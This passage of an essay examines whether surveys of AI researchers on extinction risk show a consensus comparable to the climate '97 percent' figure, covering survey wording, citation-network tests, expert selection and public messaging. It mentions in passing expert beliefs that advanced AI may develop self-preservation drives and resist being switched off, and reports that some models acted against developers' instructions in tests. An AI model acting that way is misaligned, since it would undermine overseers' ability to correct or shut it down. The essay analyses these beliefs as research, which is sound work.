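The claim that humans cause most of the recent warming has strong support from several kinds of research. Physicists have measured how greenhouse gases absorb heat, other researchers have measured the warming itself, and attribution studies have estimated how much the sun and volcanoes contributed. These researchers use common units, so they can express disagreements about the human share in degrees. The diversity of the scientists who agree is harder to judge, but 84 percent of the economic geologists in the 2019 survey accepted the claim. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement from people with nothing to lose, because their specialty includes finding fossil fuels.

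AI researchers' estimates of the risk differ so widely that there is no consensus on its size to test against Miller's conditions. The conditions can apply only to weaker claims that most researchers accept, such as that the danger deserves some work.

Even for those claims, a survey is a poor way to establish shared standards. Miller discusses Steve Fuller's distinction between a position that a group has reached together and one that individuals happen to share for separate reasons. Fuller's standard example of the second is agreement in an opinion poll, and Miller accepts that such agreement can't be knowledge based. This objection also applies to surveys of climate scientists, but a climate scientist who answers yes is usually repeating a conclusion that the field has also worked out in papers and IPCC reports. Researchers have no comparable joint conclusion about the probability of extinction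 from AI.

AI Impacts tried to make sure that respondents understood its questions by having test respondents say aloud what they thought each one meant, then revising the wording accordingly. Such testing can fix a confusing phrase, but it can't give researchers a common picture of what advanced AI will be like.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found two clusters of belief among its 111 experts. In one, AI is a controllable tool with no goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, sufficiently advanced AI develops drives for self-preservation and control. Thirty-five percent of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and 51 percent expected such drives to emerge. The clusters come from correlations between answers, so they may be two ends of a range rather than separate camps, but the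 experts still disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI is.

The evidence about extinction from AI is also less varied than the evidence about warming. Much of it consists of arguments about how a very capable system with the wrong goals would behave. Tests of current models can support parts of those arguments, but nobody can observe an extinction and trace its cause.

Many researchers may also be relying on the same few arguments. Miller cites Alvin Goldman's point that if a group blindly follows a guru, its agreement is worth no more than the guru's opinion. Someone who thinks an argument through critically does add something. However, the respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else, and it is unclear what they based it on.

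The survey does better on diversity. In 2023, AI Impacts compared respondents in industry with those in universities, and people who had studied in the United States with those who had studied in Europe or Asia. Each group's median was at least 5 percent, so the result doesn't depend on a single employer, country or academic culture.

### A test based on citations

In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman introduced a way to look for consensus without asking anyone's opinion. They tried it on settled questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and on questions then in dispute, such as whether mobile phones cause it.

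adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, explain the procedure and apply it to research on the children of same-sex couples. They collected papers on the subject and drew a network in which each citation linked two papers. A program then divided the network into communities, meaning groups of papers that mostly cite one another. A score called modularity measures how strongly the network divides into such groups. The researchers calculated it for one period after another, adjusting for the growing number of papers. If rival camps merge, modularity should fall and stay low.

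The early literature on human causes of climate change was strongly divided, but the divisions shrank quickly and stayed small. Shwed and Bearman (2012), in *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, call this pattern a spiral, because researchers settle one question and move on to new ones that build on the answer. According to adams and Light, the IPCC published its 1995 report when the literature was approaching consensus and its 2007 report well after the literature had reached it.

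In *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that Shwed and Bearman's method treats a lack of citations as disagreement and ignores whether a citation is favourable. Shwed and Bearman replied that their critics had misunderstood the role of the communities, and that sorting citations into friendly and hostile ones would require expert judgment, which the method was meant to avoid. In the research on same-sex parents, adams and Light found hostile citations from several authors, who had cited a dissenting paper only to debunk it.

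The objection would matter more for AI extinction risk than for climate. Researchers who study extinction risk and those who study present harms, such as discrimination, may ignore one another's work because they have different interests, and the method would wrongly classify this as a dispute. The method could also miss a real disagreement. If people who find the risk implausible rarely write papers about it, the existing papers could form one tight group, and modularity would be low even though nobody had persuaded the sceptics.

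Consensus is also harder to measure in a young literature. Adams and Light left out the earliest years of their data because a handful of papers could change the score substantially. They described such a period as the most basic form of "no consensus", with everyone working almost alone. Their search for "same-sex" also returned irrelevant studies of twins, and a search for "AI" and "extinction" would presumably return papers on conservation biology.

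Low modularity shows that a field no longer divides into camps, but not what its members agree on. adams and Light had to read the most-cited papers from several periods to find that out. Even if the literature on AI risk were unified, researchers might agree only that the question is worth studying.

### Who counts as an expert on AI risk

Anderegg and colleagues measured expertise by ranking scientists on their climate papers, which is reasonable when the papers are about the system in question. The same approach gives two different lists for AI. Ranking by machine learning papers puts the most productive builders of AI at the top, many of whom have never studied its dangers. Ranking by papers on catastrophic risk selects people who thought the subject important enough to make it their career.

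Few people seem to know both AI safety and machine learning well. In Field's survey, a third of the experts had at most heard of the "AI alignment problem", the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Safety researchers knew more about such ideas but were somewhat less familiar with the harder concepts in ordinary machine learning.

Professional forecasters have a record on short-term questions but no special knowledge of AI, and specialists in weapons or infrastructure may understand how a disaster would unfold without knowing what future systems could do. A survey could include all these groups, but it should report their answers separately. Any average would depend on how many people from each group the organisers had invited, just as the 66 percent figure of Anderegg and colleagues depended on the length of their lists.

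### Reasons to quote the surveys

The best argument for using the surveys is Katja Grace's point that governments have to guess about AI's future whether or not they regulate it. Their guess may not need to be precise. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance that AI kills everyone by a tenth. With 8 billion people in the world, the precaution saves an expected 80 million lives if that chance is 10 percent. At 1 percent, it saves 8 million, which would still justify a large expense. At one in a million, it saves only 800. The disagreement between researchers who say 1 percent and those who say 10 may matter less than whether the true figure is closer to 1 percent or to one in a million.

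Critics can reply that surveys are weakest on this point, since Karger and colleagues lowered estimates by an even larger factor just by changing the answer format. The calculation also requires knowing how well the precaution works, which is as hard to estimate as the risk.

Supporters also say that substantial probabilities are worth reporting even without agreement. If half of the engineers who had inspected a bridge thought it had at least a 5 percent chance of collapsing, few people would wait for the others to agree before closing it. The comparison is persuasive about how to treat disagreement, but it gives AI researchers too much credit. Engineers have seen many bridges stand and some fall, so their 5 percent estimate is better grounded than an AI researcher's. A fairer comparison might be a bridge of a new design, where the engineers' worry is a good reason to pay for an inspection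 but a weaker reason to close the road permanently.

The surveys are most useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, since no plausible amount of non-response would overturn that result. But disproving the claim would change people's minds only if they believed it, and pollsters don't seem to have asked whether they do.

### Reasons not to, and the replies

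Estimates of extinction risk from AI are forecasts that depend on what companies and governments do next, so they resemble climate scientists' forecasts of warming by 2100 more than they resemble the 97 percent figure. IPCC authors disagreed widely about those forecasts, and nobody tried to turn them into a consensus slogan. Supporters of using AI surveys this way can point out that governments routinely use uncertain climate forecasts, but governments usually see a range and the assumptions behind it.

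The answers also vary with the question's wording. Every version of the extinction question has produced a median of at least 5 percent, so supporters can reasonably cite "at least 5 percent", but they have little basis for citing an exact figure.

Many respondents build the technology they are assessing, and their interests could bias their answers in either direction. Someone who sells AI might play down the danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. People who work on safety may lose funding if others don't take the risk seriously. Agreement between people with opposing interests need not reflect the evidence, because different biases can favour the same conclusion, as in Miller's ulcer example. The similar medians in industry and universities are more reassuring, although people in both places may share professional habits and hopes.

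Tim van Erven told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction acts as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems, an objection close to Pearce and Hulme's complaint about climate messages. Grace replied that the different concerns together give a reason to be careful, and that extinction deserves at least one survey even if other subjects do too. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi mostly support her, as they found no consistent sign of such distraction.

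A slogan may also lose credibility over time. A 10 percent forecast isn't wrong if the disaster never happens, but a public that remembers only "experts warned of extinction" may think it was. If the warning led to precautions that prevented the disaster, its success would make it look wrong. The number could also fall in the next survey as abruptly as it rose in the last one. Campaigners can reduce this danger by saying who gave the figure and in what year, but slogans tend to lose such details, as the history of the 97 percent figure shows.

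The most serious long-term harm could be to the surveys themselves. Once campaigners use a survey's results for political ends, researchers know how their answers will be used, and may raise or lower them or refuse to take part. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined its survey a way to explain why. Only 12 did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI. Those two replies show that the motive exists, but 12 replies are far too few to show how common it is.

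Supporters of expert surveys can argue that a questionnaire puts less pressure on researchers than a request to sign a public statement. A survey might even weaken conformity by showing people with unpopular opinions that others share them. Both arguments are reasonable as long as the published results include minority views, which the geneticists of 1956 wrongly left out.

### Three possible messages

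The claim "Most experts think AI will cause extinction" is false for every large or notable group surveyed so far. In the latest AI Impacts survey, only 26 percent of researchers gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 25 percent chance, so the share who think it more likely than not must be smaller. Even at the Summit on Existential Security, where the most worried people gathered, the median estimate was 25 percent. The claim is easy to understand and would probably alarm people, but anyone who checked it would have good reason to distrust the next claim from the same source.

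**"Half of researchers give at least 5 percent"** is a roughly accurate summary of the 2023 survey, if "researchers" means those who replied. It now understates the result, since about half of the respondents in the latest round gave at least 10 percent. It is the most informative of the three messages because it gives both a share of people and a probability, so readers are less likely to mistake the 5 percent for the share of researchers who are worried.

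The message still leaves out that the outcome includes severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and that most respondents were given no date by which it would have to occur. It also omits that about nine in ten of those invited to the latest round didn't reply, and that a quarter of respondents put the chance at 1 percent or less. The message might also lower concern, since the public's median estimate is higher than the experts'.

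The message "Most experts say the risk deserves serious work" comes closest to the form of the 97 percent message, since it reports a share of people who accept a claim. It is also probably true if "the risk" means catastrophic harm in general. In Field's survey, 77 percent said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 72 percent of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey wanted more work on AI safety. But neither question was specifically about extinction. When AI Impacts asked about a powerful AI with badly set goals, only 46 percent thought that scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern.

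The message gets broad agreement by leaving out information. Like the 2023 statement, it gives no probability, so people with very different estimates could accept it. It also doesn't rank the risk against other problems or help anyone decide whether to slow AI down, a question that divided the same researchers almost evenly. A better version would replace "the risk" and "serious work" with what the survey measured: "About seven in ten AI researchers who answered a large survey in 2024 wanted more work on AI safety." That result is a sound argument for funding research but much weaker support for a ban.

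### Alternatives to a single figure

The simplest improvement is to publish the whole distribution, which can be done in a sentence: "A quarter of researchers said 1 percent or less, a quarter said 25 percent or more, and the middle answer was 10 percent." Readers can then see that some experts are very worried and others hardly at all, and that many must be badly wrong, because 1 percent and 25 percent can't both be good estimates. AI Impacts acknowledges this, but adds that the disagreement doesn't show whether the group's combined estimate is any good. Some readers will overreact and conclude that nobody knows anything, but that does less harm than believing in a consensus that doesn't exist.

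Surveys could also include narrower questions about what AI models have already done. Field's respondents rated the claim that drives for self-preservation "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". No result could refute that, because a believer can always say that the AI isn't advanced enough yet. A survey might instead ask about a series of claims, each reaching further beyond the evidence:

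1. In published tests, some AI models have acted against their developers' instructions.
2. Developers can't yet reliably prevent this.
3. Similar failures in much more capable systems could kill millions of people.
4. The chance that AI causes human extinction this century is at least 5 percent.

Researchers can check the first claim against published results, much as climate scientists can check an explanation against the temperature record. If nearly all of them accepted it, that would be a consensus in the ordinary sense. But campaigners might quote agreement on the first claim as if it applied to the fourth, as they have quoted agreement that humans contribute to climate change as if it were agreement that climate change is dangerous. Publishing all four results together would make that harder.

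Surveying the same panel of researchers every year would show whether they are changing their minds. AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical since 2016, which makes its rounds easier to compare, but it surveys new people each time. With a fixed panel, a rise in the median couldn't come from a change in who was invited, although the organisers would have to watch for worried or bored members dropping out. The panel should keep several wordings fixed, since a single one would preserve whatever bias it has. It should also include short-term questions with checkable answers, as the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel does, so that each member builds up a forecasting record.

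To learn more about people who don't reply, AI Impacts suggests paying some of them much more than the usual $50. If the extra money brought in researchers with much lower estimates, the published median would be too high, and the organisers would have some idea by how much.

None of these changes would explain *why* experts disagree. Thomas Dietterich complained that the AI Impacts survey focused on how much to worry, and he wanted funding for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. One way to do this is to have people on opposite sides work together, starting with the points on which Field's two clusters disagree. Each side would write down in advance what result would change its mind about, say, whether people will be able to switch off a misbehaving system. They would then agree on a test, run it and publish each side's interpretation of the outcome.

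Discussion alone may not bring the sides much closer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that it didn't for its 22 participants. But a precise list of their disagreements and the observations that would settle them is useful to a government even if nobody changes their mind. Officials setting radiation limits in 1956 could have done more with such a list than with the geneticists' public show of agreement.
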